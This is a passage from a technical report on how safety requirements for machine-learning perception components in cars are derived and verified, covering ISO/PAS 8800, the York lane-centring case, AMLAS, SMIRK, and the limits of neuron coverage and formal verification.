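| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Permits it; regulates functional insufficiencies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, replacement series begun | Regulates it through a safety argument for each project |
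| UL 4600 | In force since 2020 | Permits it if the safety case supports it |

### Objections to ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how good a learned component has to be. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to set its own limits and defend them.

The requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues wrote for their motorway module show how easily this can go wrong. One sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. Under another, the module must calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, the module makes 180,000 of them in ten hours at that minimum rate, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one. Abbaspour and colleagues present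 the list as a proof of concept, not a finished specification. Still, a team could follow every step of the document and produce such a list, and only an attentive assessor would notice the conflict.

ISO's defence is fair. A table of approved methods from 2018 would be of little use for today's end-to-end driving models, and the tables for conventional software also have little evidence behind them. But an assessor can use those tables to hold a supplier to specific methods. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the assessor has to judge the safety argument itself, which requires considerable knowledge of machine learning.

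Another objection is that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the other standards, although Salay and colleagues found that learned components can create hazards of their own. If the people who analyse the vehicle don't understand how the model might behave, they may not pass the right requirement down to the AI team. The team may also receive no requirement to refine if someone wrongly believes that QM components need no further analysis.

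Data is also central to the document's cycle, which has separate steps for specifying, designing, checking and maintaining the data. A vehicle maker that buys a general-purpose language model, as in the case Feakins and colleagues examined, can carry out few of these steps.

Finally, ISO/PAS 8800 was published only in December 2024, so there is little experience to judge it by. Researchers have applied it to the battery estimator and a stop-sign detector, among other examples, but nobody can yet show that cars developed under it have fewer accidents.

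## Can a failure target for the vehicle be turned into requirements on a trained model?

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project decides how good its model has to be. The vehicle's target is usually a number of failures per hour, while the people who train a detector measure the share of images it gets right. To convert one into the other, an engineer has to work out which wrong answers can cause an accident, how many in a row it takes, and how often such a run will occur.

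Few published projects show how to turn a failure target for the vehicle into requirements on a trained model. According to *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, people rarely discuss this step in a way that traces back to the system's safety requirements. In *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022) interviewed ten experts, who complained of unclear requirements and a lack of guidelines for choosing data.

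There is also a question of principle, because the standards give failure rates to hardware and not to software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, defends giving one to a trained model. The model's errors are systematic, but the images that trigger them arrive with certain probabilities, so its failure probability is

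P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every image x that the model gets wrong.

A detector's failure probability depends on both the model and its surroundings. It changes when the same detector moves to a foggier line, even though the weights stay the same.

### The York lane-centring case

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) is the most complete published attempt. It considers a car that keeps itself centred in its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images. A separate tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane's centre, and a controller steers. When the network finds no markings, the tracker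 extrapolates from earlier ones.

The requirements descend as follows:

| Level | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area | Failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | No lateral error above 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames | Failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | No prolonged extrapolation | At most 0.94 seconds |
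| Model | Accuracy | At least 0.889 |
| Model | Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Model | Precision | Above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared position error of correct detections | Below 0.66 m |

The top figure matches ISO 26262's hardware target for ASIL D, but here it also has to cover the network's errors. Perception's share, a little under half, is based on published failure rates for autonomous-vehicle components. The 0.66 metres comes from the geometry of the lane and the car.

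Shahbeigi and colleagues write four requirements for the component, at a level between perception and the model. They cover the position of correctly detected markings, false markings, missed markings, and long runs of frames without a detection. The component may miss up to 93 frames in a row, which matches the limit on extrapolation and implies a camera running at 100 frames per second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres.

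A conventional requirement for the same component would be that it outputs the lane positions whenever markings are visible. This sets no limit on how wrong the positions may be, or for how long. The York team therefore uses a template with a slot for each missing item:

[{context}] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

The "input number" is the number of frames over which engineers judge the component. With the figures from the case and an invented confidence level, a requirement could read: "On a dry motorway in daylight, when markings are present, the lateral error SHALL be at most 0.66 m, apart from runs of up to 143 frames, with less than a 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ chance of violation per hour, at 95% confidence." The team leaves the confidence level and the full derivations for later work.

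The context slot holds a partial operational domain, a subset of the operational design domain such as a motorway in sunshine. Engineers start with one such domain, then change one attribute at a time, such as sun to rain, and attach the model's requirements to each new domain. They continue until the domains together cover every condition that matters to the model. A detector then has to reach a recall of 0.910 in both rain and sunshine, so good results in one cannot make up for bad results in the other.

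Ten attributes with three values each would produce 59,049 combinations, so the team leaves out attributes that should not affect the camera image. For example, it keeps road surface quality but probably leaves out air temperature. Engineers record each omission so that an assessor can challenge it.

### Recalculating the accuracy limit

The derivation is easy to follow down to the 143 frames, but a recalculation shows that the step from there to an accuracy is much less well supported.

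Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that one error makes the next more likely. They set a growth factor of 1.05 per frame and require the probability of errors throughout 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. From this they conclude that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames. The following equation reproduces their result, where p is the share of wrong frames:

p × (p × 1.05) × (p × 1.05²) × … × (p × 1.05¹⁴²) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

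This gives p = 0.027. Each factor should be the probability of another error after an unbroken run of errors, so it cannot exceed 1. But the factors pass 1 at about frame 75, and the last one is about 27, so the equation overstates the danger of a long run.

If we cap each factor at 1, the same growth allows p to be about 0.24. Other assumptions about how errors follow one another give very different limits:

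| Assumption about errors | Largest permitted share of wrong frames |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent of the last | 0.86 |
| Errors grow likelier by 5% per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 |
| The same growth without the cap, as in the York case | 0.027 |
| An error is certain to persist once it starts | 0.0000000006 |

The hazard, the car and the failure target are the same in every row. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a detector that was wrong on six frames out of seven would be good enough to keep a car on a motorway, because 143 errors in a row would still be extremely rare. If errors always persist, only about one frame in 1.7 billion may be wrong.

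The paper's other limit assumes that missing detections are independent from frame to frame, although the first assumes that the network's errors depend on each other. To avoid 94 consecutive frames without a detection, the paper allows at most 79.8% of frames to lack one. This figure is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the right calculation only if the frames are independent. But a marking that is worn away or hidden by glare will usually be missing from many consecutive frames.

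The final accuracy requirement of 0.889 permits 11.1% wrong frames, about four times the 2.7% limit it is supposed to follow from. The team explains that it balanced the stricter figure against other safeguards in the car and the results of offline validation, but gives no calculation for the difference. By coincidence, 11.1% would satisfy the capped version of the growth model by a wide margin.

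The recall and precision limits have a similar problem. A detector that just meets both limits keeps its errors below 2.7% of frames only if markings appear in at most about 29% of frames. If markings appear in nearly all frames, as one would expect on a motorway, about 9% of the results are wrong. The position requirement also needs correcting, because mean squared error is measured in square metres. A value of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than perception is allowed.

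### From an hour to a run of frames

The calculation also applies its limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single run of 143 frames. An hour of driving contains about 2,500 non-overlapping runs of that length. If each had that probability of failure, perception would fail about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is about 300 times the allowed rate.

A target of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour allows each run a failure probability of only about 1.9 × 10⁻¹². This lowers the permitted share of wrong frames only from 0.86 to 0.83 if errors are independent from frame to frame, but by the full factor of 300 if errors persist.

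A simple way to see why is to ask how many independent looks at the road the 143 frames amount to. Suppose there are n, and the detector has to fail in all of them. With the paper's limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run, the permitted error share is the nth root of that number:

| Independent looks in 1.43 seconds | Permitted share of wrong frames |
|---|---|
| 143 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.000024 |
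| 1 | 0.0000000006 |

On this reading, the accuracy of 0.889 depends on roughly ten independent observations. That assumption might be reasonable for random camera noise, but it is much too optimistic for a patch of fresh tar that resembles a lane marking, because the camera sees the patch from almost the same angle for a second or more.

A detector that is wrong in 200 of 10,000 frames is 98% accurate whether the errors are scattered or consecutive. The tracker can bridge scattered errors, but 200 consecutive errors leave the car without a correct lane position for two seconds, which is longer than the 143-frame limit allows.

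The perception requirement was therefore better before the team translated it, because it limited the length of a run of wrong frames. Developers could keep that form of requirement for the model and measure runs in recorded video. Runs of 143 wrong frames should be far too rare to count directly, but engineers could measure how often an error that has lasted 10 frames goes on to last 20 or 40. This would let them check the growth factor of 1.05, for which the York team gives no measurement, against data, although extrapolating to 143 frames would still be an assumption.

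Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some errors persist until someone corrects them. They want developers to eliminate these errors and to repeat the safety process whenever validation reveals a reproducible failure. But when a model's weights are fixed, every error is reproducible with the same image, so a team would need a rule for deciding which of the frames the model gets wrong count as reproducible failures and which belong to the permitted 11.1%.

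### The same difficulty on an airport taxiway

Pai gives a similar example from aviation, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so the system is an extra layer of protection and its failure counts as minor. Pai divides the failure target between components, allows for two signs per flight, and limits the detector to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

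The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. If misses are independent and each image has a 10% chance of one, the probability of seven or more misses is

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ for i = 7 to 12 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is within the limit. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 0.9. But if a sign that the detector misses once is a sign it misses every time, perhaps because it is dirty, the system fails on one approach in ten. That is 500 times the limit.

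Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He says he assumes independence only to set the requirement, and that engineers must verify the finished detector with realistic, correlated images. His advice to verify is sound, because the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ remains a requirement and a test on whole approaches could show a violation. However, it does not justify the figure of 0.9. Consistent misses are worse than the random misses that Pai considers the worst tolerable case, and a detector can miss consistently while meeting the recall requirement exactly.

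### Counting only the errors that matter

Ordinary recall treats a missed car 200 metres away like one directly ahead. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose to count only errors that can lead to a crash. Their group, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso, starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception and divides it between dangerous combinations of a driving scenario and a pattern of errors. For each combination,

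crash rate = how often the scenario occurs × probability of the error pattern in it × probability that the pattern causes a crash.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a car turns left across oncoming traffic twice per hour, and half of the turns in which it fails to detect an oncoming car end in a crash. If the limit for this kind of crash is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car may fail to detect oncoming traffic in no more than one turn in 100 million. Suppose also that such a failure requires the oncoming car to go undetected in ten frames in a row.

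The permitted miss rate then depends on the cause. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, whereas those caused by a reflective car body continue for as long as the car is in view. In rain, the detector could miss 16% of frames, since the chance of missing ten in a row would be 0.16¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁸. For the reflective car, it could miss only one frame in 100 million. Their method uses a separate formula for each condition, which is clearly better than applying one growth factor to everything, but engineers still have to establish which formula is right. Heavy rain, for example, can also leave a film on the lens that affects every frame.

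The list of dangerous scenarios may also be incomplete. One suggestion is to estimate what is missing using a US catalogue of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. This assumes that automated cars will crash in the same situations as human drivers, but a learned detector may fail in a scene that no driver would find difficult.

Engineers follow a similar process under ISO 21448. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the engineers start from a general criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and break it down into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

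Other researchers weight errors by their physical effect. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a false object by multiplying the average braking it would require by the time it persists. A phantom car that would require braking at 4 m/s² for half a second scores 2 metres per second, which is the speed the real car would lose by braking unnecessarily. The score for a missed object is the hardest braking the car would need in any frame, up to 10 m/s². These scores rank errors but do not set how many are tolerable.

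How much an error matters also depends on the software that decides what the car does next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found in simulations that the failure rate of that software had the dominant effect on safety. In some runs the software was 100 to 1,000 times more likely to fail after a perception failure, but perception failures were rare enough to limit the effect on safety. A miss rate derived for one car may therefore be wrong for another that brakes later or keeps a shorter distance.

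### Human eyesight as the yardstick

Engineers can use human observers as the standard instead of defining a car or a person in pixels. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it doesn't affect the model's either.

They showed about 2,000 participants pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. Some pictures had artificial frost, blur, noise or altered brightness. The researchers measured the visible change on a scale from 0, for no loss of quality, to 1, for a complete loss, and looked for the point where people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to 0.84. This leads to two requirements that a computer can check:

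- Up to that point, the model's accuracy must be no lower than on the original pictures.
- Up to a similar limit, 0.91 for frost, the model must give the same answers as before about as consistently as it does after barely visible changes.

The second requirement needs no labels, so engineers can check it on any footage. None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.6% to 99.1% on images with frost. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image damage, found that no model matched people over the whole range. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the method of measuring it would be the same.

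The yardstick gives an assessor a reason for the threshold, which a recall figure of 0.910 alone does not. However, it limits only how much worse a model may become. In one of the study's own examples, a model that is right about one picture in three, both before and after a change in brightness, meets the first requirement. The study also used only single pictures, so it cannot show whether errors persist over time. It does not connect human performance to a hazard rate either. People who see a frosty picture for a fifth of a second make mistakes far more often than a SIL 4 function is allowed to fail, and a driver has much longer to look.

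### Partial specifications and contracts

The requirement to give the same answer before and after frost is a partial specification because it restricts the model's behaviour without defining a car. The necessary and sufficient conditions described earlier for a person are also partial specifications. If the object's size has been measured, engineers can use a necessary condition, such as a maximum height, to reject some wrong detections automatically.

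Such rules work best against false positives. A detector that never reports a person cannot break a rule about how tall a person may be. A sufficient condition, such as one that counts any standing figure with a head, arms and legs as a person, would expose this detector. But somebody would first have to find the figures in the test images, so the test would again depend on human labels.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts partial specifications into a contract. Under stated assumptions A about the input and the surroundings, the system must deliver certain guarantees G:

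for every input i, if A(i) is true, then G(i, output) must be true.

For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions could include a clean lens and a person within 50 metres who is at least half visible. The guarantees could limit the position error and the number of consecutive misses. They can also require the model's confidence scores to match its accuracy, so that detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

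Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so Burton instead requires a minimum probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do. Engineers estimate that probability from the share of test inputs that violate the guarantee. The estimate treats all test inputs as equally likely, but engineers can never know the exact distribution of scenes on a real road. If the tests contain too few people in dark clothing, the measured failure rate will be too low.

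Of the approaches here, the contract fits the conventional chain best. The guarantee replaces the component's requirement r, and the assumptions become part of the conditions C. The contract can also limit successive errors if the engineers treat sequences of frames, rather than single frames, as inputs. But a contract doesn't make its assumptions true, and Burton leaves it to others to argue that they are. For example, if the railway installs new equipment cabinets that hide slightly more than the lower half of each track worker, the assumption that workers are at least half visible no longer holds, and the detector can miss all of them without breaking its contract.

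## What can take the place of code review, unit tests and coverage?

A team needs evidence that a trained model meets its requirements. For conventional software, programmers get such evidence from code review, unit tests and coverage measurements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report published by BSI, shows what a team could do instead by taking a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car through the development cycle of ISO/PAS 8800.

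### A stop-sign detector from start to finish

The car has to notice a stop sign early enough to halt without braking hard. Engineers first decide how many missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles and estimate how many signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. They then consider how many detections the decision software needs before it acts, how fast the car may be travelling and how well it brakes on a poor road surface. Hawkins describes these steps without figures and arrives at three requirements on the learned component:

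- **Detection:** it shall detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **False alarms:** it shall report a stop sign where there is none in less than 1% of frames.
- **Position:** it shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins's wording of the false-alarm requirement is garbled, so the version above follows *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example. The requirement still permits almost 360 false detections an hour from a camera that takes 10 frames per second, so the decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

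The team next translates all three into a single requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The model must reach this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. Five data requirements follow. The team starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 classes of sign, and adapts them for the UK:

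| Data requirement | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Images represent what the car's camera will see | Accepts a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removes German signs that the UK does not use |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trains the people who draw the boxes and checks random samples |
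| There are equally many images of each UK sign | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| Images cover every viable combination of conditions | Adds synthetic images where heavy rain is scarce |

Some of these measures fall short of the requirements. Removing German signs does not supply the missing British ones, and merging the wildlife signs into one class does not even out the number of images of each sign. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, but the collection averages about 1,200 images per class. Even if some combinations never occur, many of the images would have to be synthetic.

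To save training time, the developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They train many candidates, test them on the 20% of images they set aside, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. They log the reasons for each decision.

People who did not develop the model then build a separate, deliberately hard verification set, with images such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also add increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The detector is meant to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but Hawkins gives no human results and does not convert 0.5 into metres of visibility. If fog on the road can be thicker than this level, the team has to improve the model or the car maker has to restrict where the car drives. Paterson and colleagues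 call their version of the haze graph illustrative, so the case demonstrates a procedure and does not show that any particular detector is safe.

### Does an average precision of 0.90 satisfy the three requirements?

To calculate average precision, a tester lowers the detector's confidence threshold step by step and records precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

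AP = ∫ p(r) dr for r from 0 to 1,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r, and is zero for any recall that the detector never reaches. Mean average precision is the mean over several classes, so for stop signs alone the two are the same.

A detector that finds 90 of 100 stop signs and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond it, so its average precision is 0.90. The detector meets the requirement on the model but misses 10% of signs, twice as many as the detection requirement allows.

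Requiring a higher average precision would only partly solve this. Because precision cannot exceed 1, an average precision of 0.95 guarantees that the detector can reach 95% recall at some confidence threshold. But the car uses only one threshold, and recall at that threshold may be lower.

Precision also depends on how common stop signs are in the test set. A detector might find 95% of signs and raise a false alarm in 1% of the frames without one. If half the test frames show a sign, its precision is 99%. On a road where one frame in 1,000 shows a sign, it raises about ten false alarms for every correct detection, so its precision is 9%.

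A box can also count as correct in testing when the position calculated from it is too inaccurate to meet the requirement. Testers count a box as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a limit such as 0.5. Suppose the car judges distance from the size of the box, and the box around a sign 60 metres away is 10% too small in both width and height. The ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the limit. But the car calculates that the sign is 60 / 0.9 = 66.7 metres away, an error of almost 7 metres where the requirement allows 1.2.

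Hawkins recognises that the team has to justify the 0.90, and suggests showing that an overlap too poor for the precision requirement also breaks the distance requirement. The team needs to show the converse, that every box that breaks the distance requirement also fails the overlap test. The box in the example breaks the distance requirement but passes the overlap test.

The team could avoid these problems by keeping the three original requirements and measuring each one on labelled video, at the confidence threshold the car will use. Average precision would still be useful for comparing candidate models. The detection requirement would also need a limit on consecutive misses, because a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame of the approach can still be right in 95% of frames overall.

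### AMLAS, the method behind the case

Hawkins's example follows a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. The University of York published it in 2021 as Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, and each has a rough counterpart in the conventional V:

| Stage | What the team produces | Closest conventional step |
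|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements on the component that do not mention machine learning | Allocation |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements on the model, and a justification for them | Software safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Detailed design |
| 4. Learning | Candidate models, a log of decisions and internal test results | Coding and the developers' own tests |
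| 5. Verification | Independent test results, and mathematical proofs where possible | Independent unit testing |
| 6. Deployment | Recorded assumptions, tests on the car's own computer and a monitoring plan | Integration testing |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for part of the safety case. The template for Stage 2 includes the claim that the requirements on the model are a valid development of the requirements on the component. A team would therefore have to justify the 0.90 there, and an assessor would know where to look for the justification.

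Stage 6 matters because the model in the car may differ from the one that passed verification. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely. The lower precision can make detection worse, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer.

Stage 1 relies on somebody else having already found the right hazards, but hazards can be missed. The developers of one hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer discovered some hazardous conditions only once it was in use, such as when it correctly found cancer but marked too little of the tissue, and they had to re-evaluate the hazard analysis.

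Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements, and the problem with the 0.90 figure supports this view. They also leave open how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for components that learn by trial and error. These components generate their own data as they act, so plans for training, testing and verification replace AMLAS's three fixed data sets. If a component learns in a simulator, the data requirements apply to the simulator, which must reproduce how the real vehicle moves.

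### Data requirements as the lowest level of specification

In a conventional project, the last thing engineers write before the code is a detailed requirement such as "open the relay after three successive excesses". With a trained model, the last thing they write is a requirement on the data. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* that the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model".

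AMLAS sorts these requirements under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the data match the place and equipment in which the model will work.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are right.
- **Balance:** no important class is too rare.
- **Completeness:** the data cover all the conditions that matter.

This restores some traceability. If a detector keeps missing half-hidden signs, an assessor can go from the robustness requirement to the completeness requirement and count the images of half-hidden signs.

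However, data requirements constrain the model's behavior only indirectly, through the data it learns from. A program that correctly implements a sound detailed design will behave as the design specifies, whereas AMLAS claims only that the data requirements make it "possible to develop" a model that meets the safety requirements. In the earlier formula, the requirements on the parts together implied the safety goal. Data requirements do not imply it, so testing has to supply much more of the evidence than it does for ordinary code.

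### SMIRK: a complete case with results

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS to produce a full safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The code, data and argument have been published.

When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a detector with about 7.5 million parameters checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK then does not brake for it. This is meant to stop the car from braking for a traffic cone.

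The team limited the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a maximum speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. Even for this very small domain, it wrote 12 requirements on the learned component and 20 on the data. It simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones, and used different human figures for training and verification.

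These are the main results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false positives. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but made missed pedestrians about 18 times as common. The team concluded that the combination met every requirement.

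The detailed results are less reassuring than the overall figure of 3.2%. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them involved adult men. The only adult man in the verification set was a road worker, and the training data contained no road workers. The anomaly detector probably rejected him because of his work clothes, although road workers were explicitly part of the operational design domain.

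The team also required that SMIRK miss the pedestrian at most once in 99% of five-frame sequences. That allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The complete system missed the pedestrian two or more times in 2.3% of sequences, so it fails the requirement as written. The detector alone passes, at 0.13%. An independent assessor could find this error by comparing each requirement with its test, without knowing anything about neural networks, which is a good argument for keeping this conventional check.

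In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both encounters counted as passes because the test required only that braking begin.

SMIRK has not led to a product. RISE, the Swedish institute that maintains it, forbids its use in real vehicles and assumes that the rest of the development satisfies ISO 26262. The simulator contains only the objects the team put in it, so the detector never had to distinguish a person from a tree stump or a mailbox. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of which partner contributed what. A real safety case would need those records to show who was competent and independent.

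### Neuron coverage

Data requirements help with traceability, but they do not measure how much of the model the tests have exercised. The simplest of the measures that count neurons instead of lines is

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons.

A neuron counts as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. High neuron coverage is very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons.

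*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) describes several of the stricter measures that followed. One uses the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data. Another imitates MC/DC and is based on how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. Others count combinations of active neurons. The study found that choosing tests by such measures was neither effective nor efficient.

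For coverage to count as safety evidence, test sets with higher coverage should reveal more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) checked this for seven measures, six pairings of models and data sets, and five test set sizes. Across the 210 configurations, coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults the tests found.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, responded with a measure based on the spread of a whole layer's outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that this measure does not qualify as a coverage criterion. The measure has no upper bound, so a tester cannot tell what share of the work remains.

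An untested line of code can lead a programmer to a forgotten requirement, but when tests fail to activate a neuron, nobody knows what situation to test next. Better statistics would not remove this difficulty, which is the main one. Neuron coverage may help researchers generate varied test images, but it should carry little weight in a safety case because it does not identify the situations left untested.

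### Coverage of the operational domain

Testers can instead measure how much of the operational design domain their tests cover. They can do this with micro operational design domains, the small sets of conditions that Schleiss and others introduced in 2022 and that Thomas and Conrad recommend for traceability. In the stop-sign case, one micro-domain could be "medium rain, no fog, no glare, dark, 10% of the sign hidden, no damage".

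Testing each micro-domain separately addresses the requirements part of the coverage issue. It also reveals weaknesses that an average hides. SMIRK detected about 97% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but only 78% of those entering or leaving the camera's view. SMIRK would fail if the 7% limit on misses applied to each condition separately.

The number of test images needed rises quickly with the number of conditions. At 100 images for each of the 1,728 combinations, testers would need 172,800 images of stop signs alone. The SMIRK team used pairwise testing, a shortcut from conventional testing in which every two values appear together in at least one test. This reduced 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction to 25. But pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Hawkins's verification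 team adds such combinations by hand, on the advice of experts.

Domain coverage misses any condition that nobody listed. A good result in a micro-domain also does not guarantee a good result on every image in it, because two pictures with the same rain, light and damage can still differ in many other ways. Domain coverage is still the best of the proposed replacements for structural coverage, because a gap identifies a situation that an engineer can photograph.

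### Robustness testing and formal verification

Robustness testing examines how the model performs in conditions between and beyond those in the collected images. Testers increase a disturbance, such as the haze in the stop-sign case, until the model no longer meets its requirement. This shows the vehicle maker how much disturbance the model can tolerate on average. But even if the average score stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, the model may miss some signs at 0.1.

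Formal verification can support the stronger claim that a particular sign remains recognisable at every haze level up to a limit. For an image x, a model f and a disturbance of strength s, the property is

f(x disturbed by s) = f(x) for every s from 0 to ε.

If a person has confirmed that the label f(x) is correct, the proof extends it to a continuous range of images, so no one has to define a stop sign completely.

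A simple way to prove such a property is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one pixel value, a, can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and another, b, between 0.2 and 0.4. A neuron that calculates 2a − b then produces a value between 0.4 and 1.0. The program passes these ranges from layer to layer and checks whether the final answer can change.

The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two neurons both output a, which can vary by 0.2, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always zero, but a program that treats the two ranges as unrelated computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the program can no longer prove a property that may well be true. More exact methods keep track of the relationships between neurons but take much longer.

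Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these methods could not yet handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications. The largest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues verified in 2026 had about 100,000 neurons. For object detectors, Paterson and colleagues point to a method for proving that small changes in an image will not cause a missed detection.

Formal verification therefore solves only part of the verification problem. A proof that a network classifies 10,000 signs correctly in haze does not show that it will correctly classify a sign with a sticker on it, or a sign outside that set.

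### Explanation methods

Explanation methods are meant to give reviewers some of what they would get from reading code. One common kind produces a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a detection. If a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings, the map may highlight the stripes instead of the person, and the team can then collect pictures of people crossing elsewhere.

Thomas and Conrad hope to use explanation methods more ambitiously, to trace requirements to parts of the network. Engineers would write down the required behaviour for each micro-domain, then use these methods to identify the parts of the network that produce it. They would have to repeat the tracing after any retraining. Thomas and Conrad present this as a possible direction and do not demonstrate it on a railway detector.

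A heat map applies to one image, and it can look sensible without reflecting what the network calculated. The team should test any explanation it wants to use as evidence. If the map suggests that the detector relies on the stripes, the team can paint them out of the image and check whether the detector still finds the pedestrian. The result is useful evidence even if the map was wrong.

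## Can a learned component be given an integrity level, and how much testing would that take?

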